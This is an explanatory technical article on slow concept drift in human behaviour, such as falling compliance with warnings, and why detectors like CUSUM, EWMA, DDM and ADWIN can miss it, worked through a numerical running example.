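# Slow Drift in Human Behaviour and Why Change Detectors Miss It

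## Models of human behaviour, their tolerances and the kinds of drift

A change detector is a statistical procedure that compares new data with older data and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than chance would readily explain. Engineers use change detectors to monitor sensors, financial transactions and the error rates of machine-learning models. They can also use them to monitor people's behaviour, such as how often drivers brake after a warning or how often clerks follow a recommendation. The detectors are meant to catch what machine-learning researchers call concept drift, which is change over time in the process that generates the data.

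Drift in human behaviour is hard to detect because much of it is slow. People get used to a signal, or learn how to get what they want from a rule, over months or years. The change in any one day can be far smaller than ordinary day-to-day variation. A description of behaviour that was accurate when checked may therefore become inaccurate without triggering the detector, which matters most where a safety argument relies on the description.

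### Relying on a model of people

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which issues instructions to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. The US Federal Aviation Administration has developed a successor, ACAS X. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) worked out regions of position and speed from which a pilot always has a manoeuvre that prevents a collision, even if the other aircraft changes course within set limits. They count any approach within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically as a failure.

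The guarantee holds as long as the pilot follows the instruction with the specified delay and acceleration. For most instructions, the ACAS X specification gives a delay of 5 seconds and then a vertical acceleration of a quarter of gravity. When the system strengthens an earlier instruction, the figures are 3 seconds and a third of gravity. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), a later paper on how to restructure such proofs, lists the pilot's reaction time among the assumptions behind the earlier ACAS X models.

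Real pilots often don't respond as assumed. In *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski used radar data to assess responses to TCAS instructions and found that pilots followed only 38% of them. Pilots ignored 58% or flew in the opposite direction. The share followed rose markedly when responses were assessed 12 seconds after the instruction, but pilots still flew almost a third incorrectly. The result also depends on what counts as compliance. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, which covers 1,176 instructions from a year of recordings over core Europe, applies two sets of criteria, one of them more lenient towards pilots who had to change their vertical speed a great deal. These findings describe the level of compliance, not a trend, so they are not evidence of drift, and they concern TCAS, not ACAS X. They do show that an assumption about people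 can be some way from the truth while the mathematics built on it is sound. The theorem has the form "if the pilot responds like this, there is no collision", so it remains true whatever pilots do, but it doesn't apply to flights on which they respond differently.

Some proposals for safe AI have the same structure. A verifier proves that a system meets a specification relative to a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. If those surroundings include people, the world model may have to describe them too.

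An argument of this kind supports a claim (no collision) with an assumption about people (how pilots respond). A verified model is a model of human response that supplies such an assumption and has been checked against data at a known date. Its tolerance is how far real behaviour may move from the model before the argument fails. One check does not show that the model will hold in later years, so operators may add a monitor, which computes a statistic from incoming data and signals a change when the statistic reaches a set value, the alarm threshold.

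UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, makes this kind of link compulsory by requiring safety performance indicators. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes how these indicators connect a safety case (the written argument that a product is safe) to data from operation. Developers compare a metric with a threshold, and a claim in the safety case depends on the result. Work from the University of York on world models for autonomous systems says that a system must detect a failed assumption and also work out what the failure means for safe operation.

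Tolerance and alarm threshold are easy to confuse. The tolerance is a limit on people's true behaviour, which nobody observes directly, while the alarm threshold is a limit on a statistic calculated from a sample of that behaviour.

### A running example

Suppose a system issues 1,000 warnings a day, and people heeded 90% of them when its designers verified their model. The safety argument needs a heed rate of at least 80%, so the tolerance is 10 percentage points. After verification, the true heed rate falls by 0.01 points a day, so every ten days the number of warnings heeded per day drops by one. At that pace, the heed rate reaches 80% after 1,000 days, or about two years and nine months.

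If people respond to each warning independently, the number they heed in a day follows a binomial distribution, and the standard deviation of the daily rate is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. The drift takes about 95 days to move the true rate by that much. The standard deviation grows as the rate falls, reaching about 1.26 points at 80%.

The running example assumes that responses are independent, which probably makes the drift easier to find than it would be in practice. Suppose instead that each of 100 people receives ten warnings a day, and that one person's responses on the same day have a correlation of 0.1 because that day's workload affects all ten. The variance then grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, and the standard deviation rises to about 1.3 points.

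### Change in the inputs and change in the response

X stands for the circumstances of a warning (its kind, the hour, the person who receives it) and Y for whether the person heeds it. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) defines drift between two dates as any difference between the joint distributions P(X, Y) on those dates, and *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) adopts the same definition. The definition sets no minimum size, so in the running example drift has already occurred on the first day, 999 days before it does any harm.

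The joint distribution is the product of P(X), how often each kind of circumstance comes up, and P(Y | X), how people respond in each. Either factor can change alone. Gama and colleagues illustrate the difference with a reader of property news. If a new editor changes the style of the articles, the inputs change but the reader's interests stay the same. If the reader buys a house and starts looking for holiday homes, they respond differently to the same articles. A change in P(X) is usually called virtual drift and a change in P(Y | X) real drift, though Webb and colleagues prefer covariate drift and class drift. The terminology is inconsistent. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists "population drift" as a name for a change in P(Y | X), while Gama and colleagues use it for a change in the population that supplies the data.

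The heed rate can fall because people respond differently to warnings or because the mix of warnings changes. Suppose people heed 98% of urgent warnings and 78% of routine ones. If 60% of warnings are urgent, the overall rate is 90%. If the urgent share drops to 10%, the overall rate drops to 80%, although nobody has changed how they respond to either kind. Whether that breaks the safety argument depends on whether the argument relies on the overall rate or on the rate for each kind of warning.

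A worse case is when inputs begin to arrive from a region that the earlier data did not cover, which *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) calls expansionary virtual drift. If verification took place during the day and the system then starts to warn night-shift workers, the model's description of their response is a guess.

The distinction also determines what data a monitor needs. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, point out that a detector can pick up a change in P(X) without outcome data, whereas detecting a change in P(Y | X) typically requires it. A log of the warnings a system issued cannot show that people have stopped heeding them unless it also records what people did afterwards.

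### Abrupt, gradual and incremental drift

Most authors define abrupt drift as one data distribution replacing another at a single moment. Gama and colleagues give the example of a new sensor with a different calibration. In incremental drift, the distribution passes through many intermediate states, as when a sensor slowly wears out. In gradual drift, the old and new distributions coexist for a time and the new one becomes more frequent, as when a reader keeps going back to old interests before dropping them. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) adds that in gradual drift both distributions stay distinct and stationary, so only their shares change. Cerqueira and colleagues use the terms in the same way.

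Webb and colleagues call drift gradual if the change within any period of a chosen length stays below a chosen limit. They call it incremental if behaviour progresses steadily, never moving back towards its starting point or away from its end point, and probabilistic if behaviour is a mixture of the old and new distributions in which the new one slowly takes over. The same drift can meet all three definitions. *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) does not separate the first two, and refers to "incremental or gradual drift". *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) observes that most dictionaries reserve "drift" for slow processes, which makes "abrupt drift" an odd phrase.

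The dispute doesn't matter much for the running example. The heed rate might fall because everybody becomes slightly less attentive each day, which is incremental drift. Or there might be two habits, an old one of heeding 90% of warnings and a new one of heeding 80%, with the new habit governing an extra 0.1% of warnings each day, which is gradual drift. The overall rate falls by 0.01 percentage points a day in both cases. Each warning is also equally likely to be heeded under either kind of drift, so if responses are independent, the daily totals have exactly the same distribution, and an operator who has only the totals cannot tell the two apart. Records of individual people might distinguish them, and the difference could matter for a remedy, because retraining a few people who have changed their habits is a different job from winning back everyone's attention.

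Slow drift is gradual or incremental drift that is hard to detect because it is small relative to the noise over the span a detector compares. So the same drift can be slow for a detector that compares days and easy to detect for one that compares years. Webb and colleagues similarly note that if abrupt changes can be small and follow one another, a long run of them is hard to tell from any other extended drift. The running example can therefore be described as either a thousand tiny steps or one long slope.

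### Measuring drift

Webb and colleagues propose four measures of drift, all based on a distance D between the distributions at two times. They leave the choice of D open but recommend a metric, under which, among other things, the distance is the same in both directions and going through a third distribution is never shorter than going directly. In their experiments they use the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 to 1. For a single rate, the difference in percentage points is enough. The table applies the measures to the running example and to a variant in which the heed rate recovers at the same pace after day 1,000.

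| Measure | Definition | Steady fall, 1,000 days | Fall and full recovery, 2,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | Distance between the start and the end | 10 points | 0 points |
| Duration | Time from the start to the end | 1,000 days | 2,000 days |
| Path length | Sum of the distances over ever smaller steps | 10 points | 20 points |
| Rate | Distance covered per unit of time at a given moment | 0.01 points a day | 0.01 points a day |

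A tolerance limits how far behaviour may move from where it was at verification, and cumulative drift measures that distance. Path length, the total movement along the way, can be large even when behaviour has returned to where it began. A drift rate must be multiplied by a duration before it can be used to judge safety.

These measures describe the true distributions and are hard to estimate from data. Gower-Winter and colleagues object that in practice all four depend on which stretch of data an analyst selects. Noise badly inflates estimates of path length. Adding up the absolute differences between successive daily heed rates over the 1,000 days would give more than 1,000 points, nearly all of it noise, when the true path length is 10.

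### How a monitor can fail, and what silence means

A monitor of the heed rate can fail in three ways. It can signal too late, after the true rate has passed 80%. Its reference can move along with the change. For example, a monitor that compares each day with the day before has to detect an expected difference of 0.01 points against noise of about 1.3 points, so it has almost no chance of detecting the drift on day 1 and no better chance on day 900. Or the change may not show up in the statistic at all, for example if people keep pressing "acknowledge" but no longer act on the warning.

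Even a monitor with none of these faults gives only probabilistic evidence, because noise alone sets off some alarms. A simple rule might signal whenever the daily rate falls at least three standard deviations below 90%, which means that people heed 871 or fewer of the day's 1,000 warnings. If behaviour never changes, the binomial distribution gives about a 0.18% chance of a false alarm on any one day. That is about one false alarm every 540 days, and about an 84% chance of at least one in 1,000 days. With a threshold of two standard deviations, false alarms come roughly every five weeks, and operators may well stop investigating them.

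The false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms per unit of time, and its inverse is the mean time between false alarms. Cerqueira and colleagues explain that a detector that waits for more data is generally more accurate but signals later, and that the right balance depends on the application. A report that a monitor has raised no alarm is therefore incomplete unless it gives the false-alarm rate set for the monitor and the probability that the monitor would have signalled if behaviour had changed by a given amount.

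In the running example, the chance of an alarm stays small for a long time. On day 100 the true heed rate is 89%, and the drift has used up a tenth of the tolerance. The three-standard-deviation rule has about a 3% chance of raising an alarm that day, compared with 0.2% if nobody's behaviour had changed.

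## How detectors with a fixed reference respond to slow change

The rule that signals when people heed 871 or fewer of a day's 1,000 warnings compares each day with the 90% heed rate found at verification. That rate is a fixed reference, a baseline that operators set once and never update. Factories have used fixed references for about a century in control charts, which track a measurement from a production process and signal when it moves too far from its target. Several drift detectors in machine learning are based on these charts, but some of them estimate the reference from the data stream, which changes how they respond to slow drift.

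The charts are easier to compare if falls in the heed rate are measured in units of daily noise. Let z be the day's shortfall below 90%, divided by the daily standard deviation of 0.95 points. If nobody's behaviour has changed, z has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. In the running example, the mean of z rises by 0.0105 a day, and the tolerance of 10 points corresponds to a z of about 10.5.

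### The Shewhart chart

The 871 rule is a Shewhart chart. It stores only the reference and the standard deviation, and signals on any day when z reaches 3. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes a more general version that uses the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable the latest data are under a specified change than under no change. For a given false-alarm rate, this chart has the best possible chance of catching a change at the moment it happens. But it ignores all earlier observations, so it does not signal after ten slightly low days in a row.

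That suits a large, sudden change. On the ramp, the expected number of heeded warnings doesn't fall to 871 until day 290. The chart usually signals much sooner, because random variation can push one day's count below that line while the expected count is still well above it. The chance of this is small on any one day but accumulates over many days. The probability of at least one alarm in the first 100 days of the ramp is about 70%, and the first alarm comes after about 80 days on average. If nobody's behaviour had changed, the probability of an alarm in 100 days would still be about 17%, so a single alarm is weak evidence of drift.

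### CUSUM and the Page-Hinkley test

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the evidence. The total starts at zero, and each day the chart updates it by the formula

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + z_t − k),

and signals when C_t reaches the alarm threshold h. The constant k is the allowance, the part of each day's shortfall that the chart disregards. If k is 0.5, a day with z = 0.8 adds 0.3 to the total and a day with z = 0.2 takes 0.3 away. The total never goes below zero, so a long good spell cannot build up credit that would hide a later decline.

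With an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5, both in daily standard deviations, the chart gives a false alarm about once in 940 days. On the ramp, the average z stays below the allowance for the first 47 days, so without noise nothing accumulates. After that, the excess over the allowance grows by 0.0105 a day, and the total after n more days is roughly 0.0105 × n²/2, which reaches 5 when n is about 31. The chart would then signal on day 78, when the heed rate is still about 89.2%. A sudden ten-point fall gives a z of about 10.5 and sets off the chart the same day, while a sudden one-point fall takes ten days to set it off. Noise shortens the average wait on the ramp to a little under 60 days, because a run of low days in the first weeks can start the total climbing early.

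The designer chooses the allowance to suit the kind of change they want to detect. For normally distributed data and a sudden shift of δ standard deviations, the log-likelihood ratio is δ(z − δ/2), so the matching allowance is half the shift. An allowance of 0.5 is best for a sudden fall of one standard deviation. Xie and colleagues report that, for an abrupt change between two known distributions, a version of CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case average delay at a given false-alarm rate. On a ramp, the size of the change differs every day, so no single allowance is right throughout.

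The Page-Hinkley test is a variant that is common in work on data streams. It takes observations one at a time, so in the running example x would be 1 for an ignored warning and 0 for a heeded one. The test stores three things:

- the mean of all observations so far, x̄_t;
- the running total m_t, to which each observation adds x_t − x̄_t − δ, where δ is the allowance;
- the lowest value M_t that the total has reached.

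The Page-Hinkley test signals when m_t − M_t exceeds a threshold λ, where M_t is the lowest value m_t has reached. Subtracting M_t has the same effect as resetting a CUSUM to zero. CapyMOA, a software library for learning from data streams, sets δ to 0.005 and λ to 50 by default. At 1,000 warnings a day, δ amounts to 5 ignored warnings a day and λ to a total of 50. These are 0.53 and 5.3 daily standard deviations, almost the same as the settings of the CUSUM above.

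The difference is that the test compares each observation with the mean of the whole stream, which includes the drifting data. If the ramp starts after a stable year, then by its hundredth day the true heed rate has fallen by 1 point and the stream's overall rate by 0.11 points. The test therefore misses about a tenth of the change. Without noise or the library's forgetting factor, it signals on day 88. It would miss more of the change after a shorter stable period.

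### What the allowance hides

If a fall levels off at less than the allowance, only noise can push the total up to the threshold. How much this hinders detection depends on the size of the allowance relative to the noise. In the CUSUM above the allowance is 0.47 points. If the heed rate fell to 89.6% and stayed there, the average z would be 0.42 and the total would tend to shrink by 0.08 a day. That is small compared with the daily noise, which has a standard deviation of 1, so chance would carry the total over the threshold about every eight weeks, compared with once in 940 days when behaviour has not changed. An operator who kept count of the alarms would notice the increase.

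With a larger allowance, the chart can miss much larger falls. Suppose a designer decides that falls of less than 5 points don't matter and sets both the allowance and the threshold at 5 points. If the heed rate settles at 86%, the total tends to shrink by a point a day, and an alarm would come about once in 55 years. If the required heed rate is 80%, missing this fall does no harm, and the chart would still detect the running example's ramp on about day 532, when the heed rate is 84.7%. But if the safety argument required 87%, the chart would raise no alarm for decades after the argument had failed.

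So the allowance has to be smaller than the tolerance, by enough to cover the further fall that happens while the total climbs to the threshold. An allowance copied from a textbook or a library default meets that condition only by luck, because it wasn't chosen to fit the safety argument.

### The EWMA chart

The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart smooths the data instead of adding them up. It stores one number, Z, which starts at the reference value, and updates it with

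Z_t = (1 − λ)Z_{t−1} + λX_t.

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and a small λ gives older observations more influence. The standard deviation of Z is that of one observation multiplied by √(λ/(2 − λ) × (1 − (1 − λ)^{2t})), a factor that soon settles at √(λ/(2 − λ)). The chart signals when Z is more than L of its own standard deviations from the reference.

With λ = 0.2, the standard deviation of Z settles at a third of the daily one, so a limit of L = 3 corresponds to a fall of one daily standard deviation, or 0.95 points. On a steady ramp, Z trails the true rate by (1 − λ)/λ days, or four days here. Ignoring noise, the chart signals on day 99. With λ = 0.1 and the same L, the lag grows to nine days but the limit shrinks to 0.65 points, and the chart signals on day 75. For slow drift, the narrower limit speeds up detection more than the extra lag delays it, although the two charts have different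 false-alarm rates.

An EWMA chart gives old observations less and less weight in Z, which limits how much evidence it can combine at once. But the reference stays at 90%, so as the true rate falls, Z follows it down and keeps getting further from the reference.

Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*, adapted the chart to monitor the error rate of a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. The textbook chart assumes a known reference, but theirs estimates it as the plain average of every error so far. Like the Page-Hinkley mean, that average slowly follows a drift. Because the estimate keeps changing, L must also change to keep the false-alarm rate constant, and they worked out suitable values of L by simulation beforehand. They criticise most drift detectors for giving users no way to set a false-alarm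 rate. Their method is mainly for abrupt change.

### DDM and EDDM

*Learning with Drift Detection*, by Gama, Medas and colleagues, proposed the drift detection method (DDM), which also monitors a classifier's errors. In the running example, an ignored warning counts as an error. After i warnings, the error rate p_i is the fraction of all warnings so far that were ignored, and its standard deviation is s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i). DDM stores p_min and s_min, the values of p_i and s_i when their sum was lowest. It issues its own warning when p_i + s_i reaches p_min + 2s_min and declares drift when the sum reaches p_min + 3s_min.

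The reasoning is that a learner's error rate should fall as it sees more examples if the process generating them stays the same, so a clear rise above the lowest past value suggests that the process has changed. Gama and colleagues treat the stream as a series of stable stretches separated by changes, and only one of their eight artificial datasets had gradual drift.

The lowest past value acts as a nearly fixed reference, because a rising error rate cannot raise it. But the running error rate responds slowly, because it averages over the entire history, which is mostly old, stable days. After a stable year, the history contains 365,000 warnings with an error rate of 10%, and s_min is 0.05 points. By day u of the ramp, the running error rate has risen by about 0.01 × u²/(2(365 + u)) points. Ignoring noise, DDM declares drift on day 98, when the true heed rate is about 89.0%.

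A longer stable history delays detection further. After ten stable years, DDM needs 155 days to detect the same ramp. A longer history also makes s_min smaller, which brings the threshold closer, so the delay on a ramp grows roughly with the fourth root of the history's length rather than in proportion to it. For a sudden change, the delay grows with the square root. A sudden ten-point fall, which uses up the whole tolerance at once, takes DDM nearly four days to detect after one stable year and more than eleven after ten. The CUSUM with a fixed reference detects it on the first day in both cases.

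When DDM declares drift, it starts a new record from the moment of its own earlier warning, which on this ramp is day 68. The learner then trains on data from days 68 to 98, when people heeded about 89.2% of warnings. This is sensible for a classifier that has to stay accurate, but it discards the record of what was verified, which a safety argument needs if it depends on the distance from 90%.

The early drift detection method (EDDM) aims to detect gradual drift better. According to *skmultiflow.drift_detection.EDDM*, a documentation page for the Python library scikit-multiflow, it tracks the average distance between errors, p′, and the standard deviation of that distance, s′. It issues a warning when p′ + 2s′ falls below 95% of its highest recorded value and signals a change when it falls below 90%.

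At a 90% heed rate, ignored warnings are on average ten warnings apart, with a standard deviation of 9.5, so p′ + 2s′ is about 29. If the heed rate drops to 88.9%, this sum is 10% lower when calculated from the new behaviour alone. But EDDM averages over all errors since its last reset. After a stable year, and with no noise, it would signal on about day 436 of the ramp, by which time the heed rate would have fallen to 85.6%. It would need 68 days to catch a sudden ten-point fall. So on a long, busy stream, EDDM is much slower than the other method, although it was intended for gradual drift.

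Noise can cause EDDM to give several false alarms before any drift begins, and each one erases its record. The limit of 90% stays the same however many errors the average covers, but the average is very unsteady over the first few hundred errors. An early chance peak becomes the maximum, and the later return to normal can then look like a change.

### How long charts take under a steady trend

Calculations without noise are only a rough guide. Statisticians usually compare charts by average run length, the mean number of observations before an alarm. A chart should have a long average run length when nothing has changed and a short one when something has. Most tables of run lengths assume a sudden shift, but a few studies have computed them for a mean that changes at a constant rate.

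Aerne, Champ and Rigdon (1991), in *Evaluation of control charts under linear trend*, compared Shewhart, CUSUM and EWMA charts. Sven Knoth reproduces several of their results in the documentation for his R package of control-chart programs, under the title *Compute ARLs of Shewhart control charts with and without runs rules under drift*. These charts all give a false alarm about once in 465 observations. According to Knoth, when the mean moves by 0.01 standard deviations per observation, very close to the slope of the running example, a Shewhart chart takes 96 observations on average to signal. Extra rules that react to several moderately unusual points close together reduce this to between 73 and 84, depending on the rule. An EWMA chart with λ = 0.133 takes 54.

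The Shewhart chart can be faster than the EWMA chart when the trend is steep. At a slope of one standard deviation per observation, the Shewhart chart takes 3.35 observations to signal and the same EWMA chart takes 3.58. An EWMA chart with λ = 0.5 is faster than both, at 3.07 observations, but it takes 71 at the slope of 0.01.

Zou, Liu and Wang (2009) compared charts that give a false alarm about once in 1,730 observations. The table below shows the charts' average run lengths, taken from Knoth's documentation for two of the package's other programs, *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift* and *Compute ARLs of EWMA control charts under drift*. Slopes are in standard deviations per observation.

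| Slope | CUSUM, k = 0.25 | CUSUM, k = 0.5 | CUSUM, k = 0.75 | EWMA, λ = 0.035 | EWMA, λ = 0.11 | EWMA, λ = 0.23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 345 | 412 | 470 | 317 | 377 | 440 |
| 0.001 | 231 | 275 | 317 | 215 | 253 | 297 |
| 0.005 | 86.6 | 98.6 | 112 | 83.6 | 92.6 | 106 |
| 0.01 | 56.9 | 61.8 | 69.3 | 55.6 | 58.8 | 66.1 |
| 0.05 | 22.6 | 21.6 | 22.7 | 22.6 | 21.1 | 22.0 |
| 0.1 | 15.4 | 14.7 | 14.2 | 15.5 | 13.9 | 13.8 |
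| 0.5 | 6.60 | 5.54 | 5.17 | 6.65 | 5.56 | 5.09 |

At slopes of 0.01 and below, the EWMA chart with the smallest weight detects the trend fastest. A weight of 0.11 is best at a slope of 0.05, and 0.23 is best for steeper trends. CUSUM charts likewise detect slow trends fastest with small allowances. The choice between CUSUM and EWMA matters less than the setting. At a slope of 0.01, the best CUSUM and the best EWMA chart are about one observation apart, whereas a poorly chosen EWMA weight delays detection by more than ten. The weight also mattered at this slope in Gan's 1991 study of EWMA charts, where detection took 52.7 observations with a weight of 0.047 and 81.7 with a weight of 0.676.

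A chart with a fixed reference takes longer to detect a slower trend, but the mean has moved less by the time the alarm comes. A tolerance limits this movement, not the time to detection. Multiplying the slope by the shortest run length in each row gives a movement of 0.16 standard deviations at a slope of 0.0005, 0.56 at 0.01 and 1.4 at 0.1.

Gan's 1992 table for a CUSUM with an allowance of 0.25 and a threshold of 8 gives an average of 475 observations before an alarm at a very slow slope of 0.0001. The same chart would give a false alarm about every 740 observations with no trend, so many of the alarms at that slope are probably noise.

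These studies assume normally distributed data, a known reference and a trend that starts when monitoring starts. The last assumption matters little for a fixed reference. In simulations of an EWMA chart with λ = 0.1 and a slope of 0.1, Knoth found an average delay of 12.99 observations when the trend began immediately and 12.78 when it began at observation 51. Unlike DDM, such a chart has a reference and memory that don't depend on the stable period before the trend, so that period doesn't delay detection.

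For the running example, the table suggests that a CUSUM or EWMA chart with good settings would signal after about two months, when the heed rate had fallen by around 0.6 points. That is late for finding out when people's behaviour began to change, but early compared with the 1,000 days the drift takes to reach the tolerance. If the system issued only 100 warnings a day, the noise would be about three times as large, and a CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5 would signal after about 130 days, when the rate had fallen by 1.3 points. A steady ramp usually goes undetected by such a chart only if the tolerance is very small compared with the noise, or if the allowance is larger than the tolerance.

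### Why operators give up a fixed reference

The calculations so far assume that the heed rate would stay at exactly 90% if people did not adapt, and that the designers measured this rate without error. Neither assumption is likely to be true.

An imprecise baseline is the simplest problem. If the designers verified their model with ten days of data, the standard error of the baseline is 0.3 points. If the true rate was 89.7% and they recorded 90%, the CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5 would give a false alarm about every 95 days instead of every 940. The opposite error is worse and harder to notice. If the true rate was 90% and they recorded 89.7%, the ramp would have to run for 30 days before the heed rate fell to the reference.

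The noise may also be larger than the binomial formula implies. The correlated responses described earlier raise the daily standard deviation to 1.3 points, and a chart built for 0.95 points would then give a false alarm about every 105 days.

The CUSUM also signals on changes that are real but harmless. If the heed rate falls by one percentage point during the summer holidays, the CUSUM will usually signal within two weeks, every summer. A change in the mix of urgent and routine warnings can have the same effect. In the earlier example, a drop in the urgent share from 60% to 55% lowers the overall heed rate by one point, and the chart signals after about ten days. If the safety argument depends on the heed rate for each kind of warning, which has not changed, this is a false alarm for the operator's purposes.

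Resetting the total to zero doesn't help, because the one-point gap remains and the next alarm comes about ten days later. On the ramp, alarms also become more frequent. Ignoring noise, the second comes 13 days after the first, and from about day 520 the chart signals every day. An operator who sees only the alarms cannot tell this sequence from a permanent but harmless change until the intervals shorten noticeably.

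Operators can address some of these problems while keeping a fixed reference. They can use a longer verification period, estimate the noise from real daily data, keep separate charts for each kind of warning and compare each month with the same month of the verification year. All of these need more data or more work, and the last needs a full year of verification before monitoring can begin. Letting the baseline follow recent data, as stream detectors with sliding windows such as ADWIN do, takes less data and work. The seasonal and harmless alarms then mostly stop, but the baseline also follows a slow ramp, so the detector can miss it.

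## Window length, forgetting and references that move with the data

A moving reference is a baseline that follows recent data. The amount of recent data it includes and how soon it drops older data affect how much of a slow ramp a detector can still pick up.

### The best window for a rate that is moving

Most windows exist to estimate something. An operator who wants to know today's heed rate can average the last w days, which reduces the noise: if one day's rate has variance σ², the average has variance σ²/w. On a ramp, though, the average describes the middle of the window and not today, so it is about w/2 days out of date. If the rate moves by s a day, the average is off by about s × w/2. The expected squared error is the sum of the two parts:

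E(w) = σ²/w + (s × w/2)².

A longer window shrinks the noise term and enlarges the lag term. Setting the derivative, −σ²/w² + s²w/2, to zero gives the length with the smallest error:

w = (2σ²/s²)^(1/3).

In the running example σ² is 0.9 (the square of 0.95 points) and s is 0.01 points a day, so 2σ²/s² is 18,000 and the best window is the cube root of that, about 26 days. With a 26-day window, noise contributes 0.034 to the squared error and lag contributes 0.017, so the typical error is 0.23 points. The exact length isn't critical. The typical error is 0.36 points with a 7-day window and 0.46 with a 90-day window.

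Because the formula takes a cube root, the best window length changes less than proportionally with its inputs. Correlated responses, which nearly double the variance, lengthen it only from 26 days to 32. A ramp ten times slower needs a window of about 122 days. Gower-Winter and colleagues likewise recommend small windows for fast drift and larger ones for slow drift. But the formula requires the slope of the drift, which an operator who needs a detector is unlikely to know.

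Some estimators fade old data out instead of dropping them all at once. The EWMA described earlier does this, and its weight λ is the forgetting factor, the rate at which the average discounts older observations (some authors use the name for 1 − λ). Combining its variance, σ²λ/(2 − λ), with its lag of (1 − λ)/λ days gives a squared error that for small λ is roughly

E(λ) = σ²λ/2 + (s/λ)²,

which is smallest at λ = (4s²/σ²)^(1/3). In the running example that is 0.076, and the typical error is again 0.23 points.

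With λ = 2/(w + 1), the weighted average has the same variance and lag as a w-day window, so the two perform equally well on a steady ramp. They differ after a sudden change. After 26 days, a 26-day window contains no data from before the change, but the matching weighted average still gives those data about 13% of the weight.

None of this measures how far behaviour is from the verified model. On day 1,000 the 26-day average is about 80.1%, with a typical error of 0.28 points (slightly more than at the start, because the noise grows as the rate falls). It estimates current behaviour nearly as well as it did on day 50. But the safety argument still relies on a rate of 90%, which is now wrong by ten points, and the window has contained no data from before the drift since day 26. This is easy to overlook because forecasts based on the average remain accurate.

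### ADWIN

If the rate of drift is unknown, a program can try to choose the window length from the data. *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) proposed ADWIN, which lengthens the window while the data look stable and shortens it when they don't, so that users don't have to guess how fast the data change.

ADWIN stores the n most recent observations, each a number between 0 and 1. After each new observation it goes through the ways of splitting the window into an older part, with n₀ observations, and a newer part, with n₁. It compares the two means with a threshold

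ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) ), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁.

If the means of the two parts differ by at least ε for any split, ADWIN drops the oldest observations and tests again, until no split has a difference that large. When one part is much larger than the other, m is close to the size of the smaller part, so ADWIN detects a change in a short recent stretch only if the difference is large. The user sets δ, which controls how strict the test is, and the n inside the logarithm accounts for testing many splits. A faster version, ADWIN2, does this without storing every observation.

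Bifet and Gavaldà prove two guarantees:

- If the true mean has not changed within the window, the probability that ADWIN shortens the window at any given step is at most δ.
- If the true means of the two parts differ by more than 2ε for some split, then with probability at least 1 − δ ADWIN cuts the window back to the newer part or to something shorter.

Both guarantees are weaker than they sound for a busy stream with slow drift. Suppose δ is 0.002 and each warning is one step. At 1,000 warnings a day, the limit on false alarms allows two false cuts a day. False cuts are far rarer in practice because ε is many standard errors wide, but that width also delays the guarantee against misses. On the running example's ramp, the true means differ by more than 2ε only once the window covers about 400 days of drift, and by then the heed rate has fallen by four points.

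For practical use Bifet and Gavaldà give a less conservative threshold, which takes account of the variance σ_W² of the observations in the window:

ε = √( (2/m) σ_W² ln(2n/δ) ) + (2/(3m)) ln(2n/δ).

For a heed rate near 90%, that variance is 0.09, well below the maximum of 0.25 for yes-or-no data. If the whole window lies on a ramp and covers w days, the means of its older and newer parts differ by s × w/2 wherever the split falls, because the midpoints of the two parts are always w/2 days apart. The comparison therefore shows only half of the change across the window. Gower-Winter and colleagues make the related point that, for a normal distribution whose mean rises steadily, a split near one end describes that end well and the other badly, while a split in the middle misstates how much the two ends overlap.

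The gap s × w/2 grows in proportion to w, while the threshold shrinks roughly as 1/√w. The two are equal when w^(3/2) is proportional to 1/s, so the window settles at a length proportional to s^(−2/3). Bifet and Gavaldà reach this result in their analysis of a ramp. The formula for the best window has the same power of the slope, and it is impressive that the method matches it without being given the slope.

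The constant in front is much larger, though. With δ = 0.002 and no noise, the window in the running example settles at about 180 days, seven times the best length, and its average lags the true rate by 0.9 points. At 100 warnings a day, it would settle at about 390 days and lag by nearly two points. ADWIN also reacts slowly at the start of a ramp. After a stable year, it first cuts its window about 120 days into the ramp, compared with 78 days for the CUSUM with a fixed reference. In the runs that Bifet and Gavaldà plot, ADWIN detects a sudden jump after about 10 steps and a slope after about 200.

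So ADWIN does detect this ramp. To keep its window at a steady length, it has to discard old data about as fast as new data arrive, and a log of its cuts would have many entries. Each cut would reflect a difference of about a point between recent data and slightly older data. By day 1,000 the noise is larger and the window has grown to about 220 days, but it no longer contains any data from when the heed rate was 90%. Its oldest observations come from around day 780, when the rate was already 82.2%.

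Whether anyone reads the log depends on how the operator uses ADWIN. Bifet and Gavaldà describe using it either to monitor a model's error rate and signal when the model needs revision, or inside a predictor to keep its estimates up to date. In the second case, cuts are routine maintenance, so nobody has a reason to treat them as alarms.

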